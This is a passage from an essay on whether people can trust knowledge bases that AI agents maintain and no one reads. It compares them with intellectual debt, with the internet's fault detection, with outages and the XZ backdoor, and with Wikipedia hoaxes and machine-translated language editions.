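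Many mathematicians worry that the classification will become impossible to check as the people who understand it die. The articles will survive, but the knowledge of how they fit together, which ones contain mistakes and how to fix those mistakes may not. If that knowledge were lost, later readers would no longer be able to check the proof, even though its text had not changed.

In 1981, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons planned a series of books that would set out nearly the whole proof in one place, in about 3,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992. The series, *The classification of the finite simple groups*, began to appear in 1994 and had reached its ninth volume by 2021. Solomon, a co-author, expected twelve in all and hoped in 2018 to finish by 2023. One of the volumes still to come was to use drafts that Gorenstein had helped write at least 26 years earlier. New authors have also joined the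 series, and they can explain the proof to others. That helps, but it is hard to know whether it is enough, because people discover that a proof has become uncheckable only when they try to check it and fail.

### Grounds for trusting a process that nobody can follow

When users can't follow a process, they have to judge it from outside. Durán and Formanek propose a way to do this for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. They start from Goldman's reliabilism, but add that researchers should be able to give reasons for thinking their ways of testing the process are reliable too. Each test could then need a test of its own, and so on indefinitely, and they admit they can't say where this ends.

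Durán and Formanek name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. One is verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. Another is robustness, which researchers test by building several different models to see whether they agree. The other two are the past successes and failures of the methods involved, and the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as stronger evidence than expert judgment, which can be idiosyncratic, but they don't try to measure how much each ground adds. In climate science, where data for validation are scarce, they think researchers have to rely more on expertise.

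Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas around airports. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the airport model had 5 to 10 percent more of the population falling ill because it assumed that people mixed more evenly. The agreement is some evidence that the timing doesn't depend on the choices that differed between the models. But both simulations began from the same starting conditions, so comparing them couldn't have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

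These grounds apply only partly to a wiki that an agent maintains. Its owner can validate a page by comparing it with its sources, and can keep a record of the agent's mistakes. But verification has no close equivalent, because no equations determine what the right page would be.

The main objection is that a track record covers only cases like those already tested. Durán and Formanek accept that a reliable process is likely to stay reliable only in similar situations, and that a method with a long history of success in one field may fail in another. But someone who doesn't know how a process works may not know which similarities matter. Jonathan Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) describes how students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged. Google's image classifier then labelled it guacamole with complete confidence, although to a person it was just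 like the thousands of cat pictures the classifier had labelled correctly.

The students were trying to fool the classifier, and most users will never meet a picture like that. But ordinary changes can cause the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has summarised 500 news stories accurately, and its owner then gives it a 200-page court judgment. The 500 successes may not be relevant if length or legal language affects the agent's accuracy, and the owner can't tell from the record whether they do. The owner could test the agent on a few judgments first, but would have to realise that they were a new kind of case. A user can have good evidence that a process is reliable without understanding it, but understanding it helps in deciding how far that evidence extends.

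### Intellectual debt

People take on what Zittrain calls "intellectual debt" when they use answers that work without knowing why they work. They get the benefit now and leave the explanation for later. Aspirin dates from 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain thinks that machine learning will spread this debt from drug discovery to many other fields, and that companies content with answers may draw money and researchers away from the search for explanations.

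He also worries about what happens when such answers meet. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million for a used book about flies. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's, probably because it didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each rule makes sense alone. Together they multiply the price by

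0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

in every round, so it rises by about 27 percent a day. If the book had started at $50, it would have passed $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Either seller could have explained its own rule, but the rise came from the product of the two numbers, and neither seller seems to have been watching that.

The same thing could happen in a wiki. Suppose one agent settles disagreements between pages by keeping whichever has the later date, and another updates a page's date whenever it tidies the formatting. Both habits are reasonable, but if the second agent tidies an outdated page, the first will use it to overwrite a correct one. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

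Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and each new drug doubles the total number of possible combinations. Someone who knows how two drugs work can sometimes predict that they will interact, for example because the body clears both in the same way. Without that knowledge, people often discover the interaction only when patients fall ill. Zittrain therefore suggests keeping a balance sheet of intellectual debt, a record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for the explanations that matter most. He would worry about machine-generated medical advice, but not about a machine-generated pizza recipe.

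### Why medicine can use drugs that nobody understands

Medicine is also the best evidence that intellectual debt can be worth taking on. People took aspirin for almost a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and Zittrain himself says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of such an explanation. By the same reasoning, it may seem unfair to require people to understand a knowledge base before they use it.

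But patients have the evidence of randomised trials, and readers of an unread knowledge base may have nothing equivalent. In a randomised trial, researchers decide what outcome they will measure and choose by chance which patients get the drug. In a large enough trial, this tends to even out the differences between the groups, including ones nobody has thought of, so the researchers can credit the drug with an improvement without knowing how it works. Doctors can also learn from the trial what dose was tested and on what sort of patient, which gives them some idea of the limits of the evidence.

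A drug trial with 3,000 patients tests one claim on all of them, whereas a wiki with 3,000 pages contains many thousands of different claims, each of which may never have been tested. The wiki's owner could check a sample of pages to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but this wouldn't show which of the other pages were wrong. The agent may also rewrite a page after someone has checked it, while a drug stays the same after its trial.

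Zittrain points out that drug trials miss many harmful interactions, which come to light only after the drug is on the market. But a patient who has a bad reaction usually knows that something is wrong and can tell a doctor what they took. Someone who makes a bad decision because of a false sentence in a wiki may never find out that the sentence was false.

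## The argument from the internet, and where the comparison fails

People depend on the internet, as they do on medicine, although nobody fully understands it. At first sight, the internet looks closer than medicine to an encyclopedia that no one has read. In *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), a software engineer retells a story from Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. A sociologist had complained that fewer than one in five Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli could picture the vibrating diaphragm in the handset, but he wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routes long-distance calls, suppresses echoes or lets rival companies share it, and he ended up asking whether anyone knows how their telephone works.

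The post's author asks the same about an old interview question: what happens when you type a web address and press Enter? Probably nobody could give a complete answer, which would run from the signal the key sends inside the computer to the way a Wi-Fi chip encodes data in radio waves. The author, who is writing about software that AI helps to produce, expects AI to make the problem worse but adds that "it's a situation that we've been in for a long time". A contributor to Edge, a website of essays by scientists and other thinkers, is calmer, writing that none of us understands more than a sliver of human civilisation, yet we live in it without being terrified.

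Neither writer applies the point to knowledge bases, so the reassuring argument below is a reconstruction:

1. No one understands the whole internet, or has read everything on it.
2. Society depends on it all the same, mostly with good results.
3. Agent-maintained knowledge bases are like the internet in the respects that explain those results.
4. So it would also be justified to depend on agent-maintained knowledge bases.

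Other writers have taken similar facts as a warning. The computer scientist Danny Hillis observed in *The Dawn of the Entanglement* (2010) that more and more decisions come from computer systems that feed information to one another while they keep changing. He wrote that it was already hard to find out whether a person or a computer chose the route of your flight, and predicted that soon "no human will know the answer". Hillis has also compared people's relation to technology with a farmer's to his plants, which do roughly what he wants without his quite knowing how. Samuel Arbesman took up this idea in a book, according to a review from Connecticut Public (2016). The worry is older than the web. According to Eurozine, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a chapter on "incomprehensible programs" in 1976. Teams had worked on these programs for years, and most of the original programmers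 had left by the time anyone used them.

Nobody understands the whole internet, and it sometimes fails suddenly, over a wide area, in ways that are hard to diagnose. The warning is that agent-maintained knowledge bases share the features that explain those failures, so depending on them would be dangerous.

### How to test an analogy

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source, and the case they want to learn about the target. Here the source is the internet and the target is an agent-maintained knowledge base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting the similarities between source and target doesn't show how strong an analogical argument is, because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion.

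In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The case being argued from (the source) and the case being argued about (the target) must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument attributes to the target. The target must not be known to lack any property or causal relation that is essential in the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, so Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that heat isn't conserved.

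Hesse's conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He had noticed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, but he knew of no cause that connected them with the attraction to points. Paul Bartha's test, from 2010, would allow such cases. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or not, between the known similarities and the feature in question, and no critical difference in the target that would break that connection.

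A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing too, but that makes life there less likely, because the microbes survive in spite of the cold. The most striking similarity between the internet and an unread wiki is that no one understands the whole of either, and this similarity is like the cold. Nobody thinks the internet works because nobody understands it. The comparison is reassuring only if the wiki also shares whatever lets the internet work anyway.

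How strong the analogy must be depends on what it is meant to prove. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made", so he was only claiming that his idea deserved a test. If the comparison with the internet is meant to show that agent-maintained knowledge bases are worth trying, it needs little support. But the argument above concludes that depending on them is justified, which needs much more support.

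The philosopher John Norton doubts that good analogies follow any general rules. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases it compares, so people have to investigate each analogy separately. Even someone who favors Bartha's test has to investigate the facts here, because applying the test requires knowing why the internet works.

### The internet is not the web

Hillis complains that even well-informed people confuse the internet with the web. The internet is the worldwide network of computers that moves data. The web is one of the services that use it, and consists of written pages. He compares these people to early electricity customers, who thought they were buying electric light.

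The difference matters a great deal to the second premise. If a web page falsely says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the network has still worked perfectly as long as every letter arrives. When people say that the internet mostly works, they are usually thinking of the network's record of delivering messages and films. The web's record as a source of true statements is much more mixed, and people who use it well don't trust all of it equally.

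The network has a better record than the web, but the reassuring argument can't rely on that record because the network does a different job from an agent-maintained wiki. Such a wiki is a collection of written claims, so it is more like the web, whose record doesn't support trusting a page merely because it is there. Some parts of the web, such as Wikipedia, have a good reputation for accuracy, but human readers correct them, and most of the wikis in question don't have such readers.

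### Why the network works

Engineers built the internet in layers. When a browser requests a page, one layer of software divides the data into small packets, another addresses them and chooses where to send them next, and the equipment at the bottom turns them into radio waves or flashes of light. Each layer relies only on what the one below is specified to do, so someone can write a browser without knowing whether the data will travel over copper or glass.

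Hillis gives the example of a program that needs the current time. It calls a ready-made routine, which gets the time from the operating system. The operating system gets it from other computers, using a set of rules called the Network Time Protocol. Those rules had moved from version 3 to version 4, and most programmers never had to care. Programmers are not supposed to rely on another system's inner workings anyway, because its owners will probably change them.

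This is only possible because the promises are public and everybody uses the same ones. The blogger apenwarr recalls being asked how the whole world came to agree on one address format when people can't agree on the size of a pint. Anyone can read the standards and build equipment that follows them. Tens of thousands of separate networks have done so, and when a link between two of them breaks, traffic can often take another route.

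The network also detects many of its own faults. For each packet, the sender calculates a number called a checksum from the contents and sends it with the packet. In a simplified example, a packet contains the numbers 72, 105 and 33, and its checksum is their total, 210. If interference turns the 105 into 106, the receiver gets a total of 211 instead of 210 and discards the packet. Real checksums use a more elaborate calculation, and a few damaged packets still get through.

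Packets that never arrive are just as easy to deal with. The sender numbers its data, the receiver confirms what it has got, and the sender repeats anything that goes unconfirmed for too long. If one packet in a hundred goes missing, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing the same packet five times in a row is

0.01<sup>5</sup> = 1 in 10 billion.

So the network can be much more reliable than its links, and no one has to look at the message, let alone understand it.

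Layers still require understanding, but they divide it among many people. One reader of the Surfing Complexity post had worked on an early digital telephone switch in 1977. The team planned to arrange its software in tidy layers, but couldn't fit a century of telephone engineering into them. The programmers spent their days visiting a veteran engineer called George, who told them from memory or from his binders what the old equipment would do next.

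Simon Wardley, a writer on technology strategy, makes a more general objection in the comments. He argues that an executive who never looks at the code depends on people who do, so someone in the chain still understands it or could recover that understanding. With AI-written code, he fears that "the delegation has extended to comprehension". If he is right, the first premise covers two very different situations. No one has an overview of the internet, but its parts had authors who understood them, while a page written by an agent may never have had such an author.

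Wardley concedes that companies often find it hard to recover an understanding of their old software, so the chain was never perfect. A wiki is also easier to recover than old code in one way, since its owner can read it in plain English. But to know whether a page is right, he also needs the evidence, such as George had in his binders.

### The false route to YouTube

On 24 February 2008, most of the internet briefly sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on to their neighbours. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the more specific one. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom, under government orders to block the site, announced a route to 256 of them, including all three that youtube.com used. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the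 rest of the world.

CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, by Martin Brown of the monitoring company Renesys, shows how fast the false route spread. The first sign of it appeared at 18:47:45 UTC. Fifteen seconds later nine networks were carrying it, and by 18:49:30 the number had reached 97. Brown estimates that a little more than two-thirds of the internet saw the route.

According to *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, YouTube responded after about 80 minutes. It first announced the same 256 addresses, which won back only some of the traffic. Eleven minutes later it announced two blocks of 128, which were more specific than Pakistan Telecom's. PCCW withdrew the false route at about 21:00, a little over two hours after it appeared. Brown credits YouTube's staff with detecting the problem. Other engineers saw it in their routing tables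 and discussed it in *YouTube IP Hijacking*, on the NANOG mailing list. People could tell something was wrong without looking for false routes, because the site had stopped loading.

Routers received the announcement exactly as Pakistan Telecom had sent it. The table that one engineer posted lists the route as "valid, external, best", where "valid" means only that the router could use it. Brown calls the arrangement "transitive trust", in which each network accepts the routes its neighbour has accepted. This resembles Hardwig's chain of people who each rely on the next, except that this chain ended with a network that had no right to the addresses.

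PCCW did not verify the announcement, although it could have. Pakistan Telecom handled fewer than a thousand address blocks, so PCCW could have kept a list of them and rejected anything else. RIPE NCC says operators can stop such routes from spreading by configuring their equipment properly.

### The oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, many of the sites that use it showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when its engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. A program that queried the database every few minutes then began to get duplicate rows. It put them in a file that Cloudflare used to recognise bots, and sent the file to every machine in the network. The software on those machines normally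 used about 60 entries and could accept at most 200. The new file had more than 200, so the software crashed.

Visitors got the first errors at 11:28. An automated test caught the problem three minutes later, and a person began investigating a minute after that. People outside Cloudflare could see the problem too. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes, reports failures across many sites within minutes.

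Finding the cause took much longer. Only part of the database had received the change, so the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts elsewhere, went down by coincidence. They became confident that the file was responsible only at 13:37. They replaced it with an older version by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

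Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its software, which crashed when it received the bad file. Customers still on the old version saw no errors, but that version wrongly gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Cloudflare explains in detail how it detected the errors, but doesn't describe any alarm that the wrong scores set off.

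### The backdoor in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, widely used on Linux. Anyone can read its code, but for years it depended on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent him a harmless improvement in October 2021, and many more followed. In 2022 two other correspondents complained about how slowly the project was moving. When Collin mentioned his mental health, one of them suggested that he hand over part of the work. Both correspondents were probably invented to put pressure on him. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

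On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Most of it was in files that looked like test samples. Such samples are normally unreadable, so nobody would have reviewed them carefully. The script that activated them was only in the release packages, not in the public source code repository.

Some people soon noticed that something was wrong. In early March, a tool that checks how programs use memory reported errors at the point where the backdoor began. Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then altered the backdoor to stop the errors.

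Andres Freund (2024) describes in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* how he found the backdoor. He had seen the memory errors and noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the compression software, even though he was "not a security researcher". He warned the makers of Linux privately on 28 March, 34 days after the backdoor went in, and everyone else the next day. By then it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

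Open code clearly helped Freund once he was suspicious, but no reader had spotted the backdoor before that. He noticed it because it was slow. One step searched the computer's memory for functions to replace, and with a quicker search the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for a long time. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) cites a report that the same account had replaced a function in another project with a less secure one in 2021. That change caused no such slowdown, and no one noticed it at the time.

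The usual reasons for trusting an open project were not much help here. Jia Tan had more than two years of good work, the kind of track record that Goldman recommends that novices look for. Linux has many separate versions, but several took the same file from the same project, so their number gave little protection.

### How far the warning applies

The warning argument has to pass the same tests as the reassuring one, and it passes them only for some knowledge bases. YouTube's traffic was misrouted worldwide because networks automatically accepted one another's announcements. Cloudflare's file did so much damage because the company sent it to every machine within minutes. A large public wiki that other agents copied from without checking would share these features. Newton's wiki doesn't, since he is its main user. An error there could mislead him, but it couldn't spread across the world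 as Pakistan Telecom's announcement did.

In another respect the warning is too mild, because a false sentence in a wiki doesn't produce the kind of symptoms these failures did. The people who dealt with the failures could start from a site that wouldn't load, a page of errors, or a login that took half a second too long.

### Packets and sentences

The third premise of the reassuring argument also fails here. The network deals well with lost and damaged packets because the receiver has something to check them against. A missing packet leaves a gap in the numbering, and a damaged one doesn't match its checksum. But if a page gives the wrong year for a treaty, the sentence arrives complete with a correct checksum, and a reader who requests it again gets the same wrong year. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the sentence with the treaty itself, which isn't in the packet.

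In Bartha's terms this is a critical difference. Layers and open standards let people build a network without understanding all of it, but they also need an easy way to detect faults. A wiki can have layers and a public format and still be full of false sentences. Only some of its faults are like lost packets, in that a program can detect a dead link or a file that won't open, whatever the page or file was about.

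Even the network's own systems deal poorly with answers that arrive on time but are wrong. Amazon's cloud service had a large outage in October 2025, a month before Cloudflare's. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of a program were updating the address list for a database. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left the database with no addresses, and the programs couldn't fix the problem themselves.

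One side effect bears directly on the third premise. Amazon's Support Center, where customers report problems, moved to another region during the outage, as its designers intended. It relied on a separate system for account information and was designed to bypass that system if its responses failed. But the system responded with invalid information, so the bypass didn't operate and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

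The internet handles some claims well, such as the time of day. The Network Time Protocol can compare several clocks and ignore one that disagrees with the rest. This works because there is a single right answer and the clocks don't usually go wrong together, whereas language models that learned from the same text may.

### Finding errors by acting on them

A defender of the reassuring argument can reply that false claims also cause noticeable problems once people act on them. A passage on apenwarr describes a motorcycle mechanic who honks the horn to see whether the battery works, and calls this a true scientific experiment. Anyone who follows a wiki's instructions is likewise testing them, intentionally or not. Freund noticed the slow logins while using a computer that ran XZ Utils, not while auditing the software.

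This is a good reply for many practical claims. If a page gives the wrong command for installing a program, the command fails and the reader knows within seconds. If it gives the wrong time for a train, the reader finds out on the platform. In both cases the error has a visible effect, and the reader notices it while they still remember where the information came from. The mistake also does little harm. Testing a claim this way would be dangerous if the page said that the power to a cable was off.

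The reply is weaker where chance affects the outcome. Suppose a page wrongly says that a new drug is as safe as an older one, when the risk of a bad reaction is 2 percent with the new drug and 1 percent with the older one. A doctor who gives the new drug to 100 patients has about a 60 percent chance of seeing two or more bad reactions. With the older drug, the chance would be about 26 percent, so she can infer very little from seeing two. Someone could detect the difference by pooling the results of thousands of patients, but that would require a study beyond ordinary use of the drug.

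People can often act on a false claim about the past without discovering the error. A student who gives the wrong year for a treaty in an essay will find out only if the marker knows the right one. If a page misreports why a politician resigned, a journalist can repeat the error for years without consequence.

Some false claims prevent the action that would expose them. Suppose researchers at a laboratory are considering an experiment, and they read on the laboratory's wiki that another group tried it in 2019 and it failed. The laboratory sensibly spends its money on something else. If the page is wrong and the experiment would have worked, no one there will run it and find out.

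## How readers catch errors, and what happens on pages without readers

When acting on a false claim doesn't expose it, the claim usually stays until someone who knows better reads it. Wikipedia relies on such readers more than most reference works do, because nearly anyone can change nearly any page and its defences are mostly ways for other people to notice and undo bad changes.

Each article's history keeps every earlier version and the time of each edit. An editor who finds a bad change can revert it, restoring the previous version, with a click or two, so most vandalism takes less effort to remove than to write. Editors also keep watchlists, which show the latest edits to the articles they choose. A chemist with 200 articles on her watchlist can read only the few sentences that changed. Bots check new edits across the whole site more crudely, by comparing them with past vandalism and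 reverting the most similar ones.

According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, Wikipedia articles must use reliable third-party sources that people can check, and must not contain original research. So a reader who doesn't know enough chemistry to judge a claim about a compound can still check whether the source supports it.

Watchlists and bots cover only recent changes. If an error gets past them in the first few days, its removal depends on someone happening to read the page.

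### How long an error should last

People often argue that with so many readers, someone will soon notice a mistake and fix it. This is true only if at least one of those readers is competent to recognise the mistake, and is able and willing to change the page. Suppose a page gets v views a day, and each view has a chance p of leading to a correction. The mistake will then last, on average,

1 / (v × p) days.

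If the chance p that a view leads to a correction is one in 10,000, an invented figure, a mistake on a page with 10,000 views a day lasts about a day. On the median English article, which gets under 1,000 views a year, it lasts more than ten years, and on one of Morris's two moth articles it lasts more than 3,000 years. The real value of p must vary a great deal, and is surely higher for a misspelt name than for a wrong boiling point. If nobody who reads the page could recognise the mistake, p is zero, and more views won't get it corrected.

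### Hoaxes on English Wikipedia

Some of the best evidence on how long falsehoods last comes from hoaxes, which are articles about things somebody made up. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 of them from English Wikipedia. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers there have patrolled new articles and flagged suspicious ones. Editors then discuss whether to delete the flagged articles. The study counted an article as a hoax if it had been patrolled, flagged as a hoax and deleted, and it measured survival as the time from patrol to flagging.

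Editors flagged 90 percent of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92 percent within a day and 96 percent within a month. About 1 percent, or some 200 articles, survived for more than a year. Detection slowed sharply once an article was no longer new. A hoax that had lasted a day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting another year.

These figures make Wikipedia look better than it is, because the study could count only hoaxes that someone eventually found. Kumar and colleagues trained a program to recognise hoaxes and ran it on the site, where it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article, which had been up for six years and 11 months. The study also left out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no label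 for them.

If p were the same for every hoax, readers would catch hoaxes much sooner on busy pages than on quiet ones. Kumar and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between daily views and survival time among hoaxes that had lasted at least a week. Twenty-four hoaxes got more than 10,000 views each before anyone caught them. So p must have differed a lot between hoaxes, presumably because some were better made or had readers who knew less about the subject.

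The most successful hoaxes looked like ordinary articles. In the study, 301 hoaxes lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. These had a median of 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, compared with 12 for genuine articles created on the same days. Hoaxes caught at patrol had a median of zero. Genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes had a median of only three, so editors seem to have judged partly by formatting.

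The successful hoaxes differed from genuine articles more in ways that a reader wouldn't see. A quarter of them came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with about 3 percent of genuine articles. Some hoaxers also seem to have added a mention of their invention to another article first. Among successful hoaxes with an earlier mention elsewhere, 24 percent had got it within the hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5 percent of genuine articles with an earlier mention.

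Kumar and colleagues also tested whether ordinary readers could spot these hoaxes. They matched 64 of them with 64 genuine articles of similar length and appearance, made 320 pairs, and paid people online to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. The raters were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were too quick to suspect short articles and ones with few links. Most raters mistook the genuine article on Better Made Potato Chips for the hoax, but nearly all of them correctly identified "Mama Mo Yeah" as a hoax.

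The researchers' program was right on 86 percent of the same pairs. Using only the articles' appearance, it scored 47 percent, no better than guessing, so its success came from other signals, such as the creator's past edits and the links among related articles. Ordinary readers may do worse than the raters, who knew that one article in each pair was false. But some ordinary readers already know the subject, and all of them are free to search.

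### Errors that only some readers can see

Readers can spot some errors from the page alone, such as an obscenity in a biography or a death date earlier than the birth date, but to spot others they have to know something that isn't on the page. Wikipedia's editors gave "good article" status to an article on an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", and it kept that status for about five years until someone exposed the hoax in 2012. The article evidently had readers who cared about quality, but none of them knew enough history to realise that the war never happened.

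Scots is a close relative of English and the language of many of Robert Burns's poems. In August 2020 a Reddit user called Ultach revealed that an American teenager who didn't speak it had written around 20,000 articles in the Scots edition of Wikipedia, about a third of the total, as Neatorama's *The Scots Wikipedia was Mainly Written by a Teenager* (2020) reports. Wordsworth (2020), in *The hijacking of the Scots language*, puts his share between a fifth and a half. The teenager had started at 12 and become an administrator. He wrote mostly English, and apparently took the Scots words from an online dictionary.

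Wordsworth quotes a passage in which "ane oot o ilka sax humans" belongs to the Roman Catholic Church, and one in six is about right. An English speaker checking the articles for facts could have read many of them without finding much wrong, because only a Scots speaker could see the problems with the prose.

Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) reports that some Scots speakers had been pointing out the errors in Scots Wikipedia for years. According to Wikipedia's own article on the edition, a Slate writer in 2014 compared the text to a transcript of someone speaking English in a Scottish accent. One editor had proposed closing the edition, thinking it was a practical joke. But fixing the errors also meant rewriting thousands of pages, which few competent people were willing to do, and the most productive editor was the one making the mistakes. The edition now has about 34,000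 articles, down from 60,000.

The Chinese edition had far more competent readers, but its largest known hoax lasted longer than most. An editor called Zhemao claimed to have a degree in Russian history and a father who was a diplomat. From 2010 she invented states, battles and aristocrats in medieval Russia. NextShark's *Woman caught writing fake Chinese, Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia* reports 206 fake articles and contributions to hundreds more. She used at least four false accounts, which vouched for one another. This looked like agreement among several editors to anyone who took the accounts for separate people, but by Goldman's test it provided no evidence.

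The novelist Yifan exposed her in June 2022. While researching a book, he had come across an article on a great silver mine at Kashin, a real town in Russia. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia* reproduces Vice's account of the article, in which peasants discovered the mine in 1344 and more than 40,000 slaves and freedmen worked there. According to Sixth Tone, Yifan became suspicious because the Russian articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, and because a footnote on medieval mining methods led to a paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century.

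Yifan didn't need to be a historian to notice that footnote. The claims about the mine were unverified but could have been checked, and any reader who opened the source could have had the same doubt. The citation may even have discouraged people from checking, since a page with footnotes looks as if someone has already checked it.

### Editions with hardly any speakers

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had the opposite problem, because its errors were obvious to anyone who knew the language, but almost no one who knew it was there to see them. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took charge about four years before the edition closed. It had some 1,500 articles then, and he deleted nearly all of them, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. That same month, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages accepted a proposal to close the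 edition. The committee wrote in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and that machine translators had often produced nonsense. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but the edition had only one active administrator to find and remove this text.

Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40 and 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine translation.

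These pages can do harm even if no person reads them, because AI companies collect them as training text. A few thousand bad articles hardly matter to a model learning English, which has so much other text, but in a small language they may be a large part of everything online. A German team found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages. Kevin Scannell, who builds software for endangered languages, told the magazine that the models get no grammar books or dictionaries, only the text. If the text is bad, the model learns bad grammar, people use the model to translate more articles, and the next model learns from those.

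This can lead to small-scale model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from other models' output. Each step is plausible, and at least one language had many bad pages, but AI companies keep much of their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much damage has followed. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes the risk as especially serious for Greenlandic, which is already under pressure in schools and government offices.

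### Accurate pages that nobody reads

A page can be accurate even if no one reads it. Lsjbot, the program that made most of the Cebuano Wikipedia's millions of articles, takes facts about species and places from databases and puts them into fixed sentences. It doesn't translate, and it doesn't compose sentences as a language model does.

Suppose a database gives a lake's height above sea level as 412 metres, and a bot inserts the figure into a template sentence that it uses in every article about a lake. If a competent speaker wrote the template, the grammar is right in every article, and the height is right as long as the database is. A speaker can check the template once for all hundred thousand articles, and the specialists who maintain the database check the figures.

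The bot will also copy the database's mistakes. If the database lists one lake twice under two spellings, the encyclopedia gets two articles about the same lake. If the specialists later correct a figure in the database, the article keeps the old one until someone runs the bot again. The bot may also have a faulty rule, such as one that treats feet as metres, which would give the wrong height in every article where the database recorded it in feet. Because all those articles would have the same error, one reader who notices it can lead the programmer to correct them all. A language model that summarises a thousand documents may make a different mistake in each, so fixing one doesn't fix the others.

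So a large number of unread pages is not by itself evidence of many errors. Lsjbot's articles could be more reliable than Zhemao's, which had many more readers. The reliability of Lsjbot's articles depends mostly on the databases they draw on, and a reader of Cebuano Wikipedia would have to check those databases to assess it.

### Wikipedia in 2026

About 330,000 of Wikipedia's active users work on editions other than the English one. A few large editions have most of these users, though the average across the 340 or so other languages is nearly a thousand per edition.

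Wikinews, a sister project of Wikipedia, shows what can happen when a wiki no longer has enough support. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reports that the foundation behind both projects decided to make all 31 active editions of Wikinews read-only. People can still read the old stories but can no longer correct them.

English Wikipedia has many editors by comparison, but they have had trouble keeping up with AI-written text. Some of it came from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate articles with language models. OKA's founder reports in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that, in a study of 119 articles, translators changed 27 percent of the machine's text before publishing. Between 5 and 6 percent of the errors altered the meaning of the original. Such an error can appear in fluent English, so a reader who knows only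 English won't see it. About a quarter of the corrections fixed weaknesses already in the source article, which is a benefit of having someone read the page closely.

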